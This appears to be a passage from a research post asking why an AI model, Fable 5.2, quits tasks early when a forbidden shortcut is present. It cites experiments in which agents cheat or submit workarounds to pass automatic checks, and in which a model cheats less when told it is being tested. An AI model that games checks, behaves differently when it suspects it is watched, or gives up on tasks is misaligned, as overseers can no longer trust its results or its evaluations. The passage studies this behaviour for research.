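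The model stopped earlier on tasks that contained a shortcut. If the tasks were otherwise the same, the shortcut caused this, just as the tag caused the needless searches. Training may have penalised the use of shortcuts, and the model may have learned to give up on tasks that contain one instead of ignoring the shortcut and continuing. The shortcut would then be a surface cue for giving up. But the finding does not show that training created such a rule, and the same behaviour could have other causes.

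The model might, for example, suspect that it is being tested. An earlier experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used an environment from Goodhart Labs' benchmark that tempts agents to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had less effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A conspicuous forbidden shortcut could have a similar effect if the model takes it as a sign that somebody is watching.

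This result is tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose an environment and a prompt change that seemed likely to be revealing. The post's first title called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice later became less sure of that description. The measured drop does not depend on whether the model is paranoid, since a model can respond to a statement about testing for many reasons.

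Another possibility is that the model stops because it expects to fail. In *separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, an agent faced 258 errors and had to get its code past an automatic check. When told that only complete success would earn credit, the agent began a genuine repair in 1 of 100 runs. When told that partial fixes would earn proportional credit, it began one in 41 of 100 runs, and in 18 of the 100 it ran out of steps while still repairing. It submitted a workaround in 12 of 100 runs under each condition. The promise of partial credit therefore led the agent to attempt repairs more often but didn't change how often it cheated, even though no credit was ever given.

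If low expectations explain the early stops, a promise of partial credit should make Fable 5.2 persist longer with or without the shortcut. If the model stops early because it suspects a test, telling it that it is being tested should make it stop early even without a shortcut. Neither experiment would show how the behaviour arose. To find that out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for shortcuts, then compare how long they keep working when a shortcut is visible.
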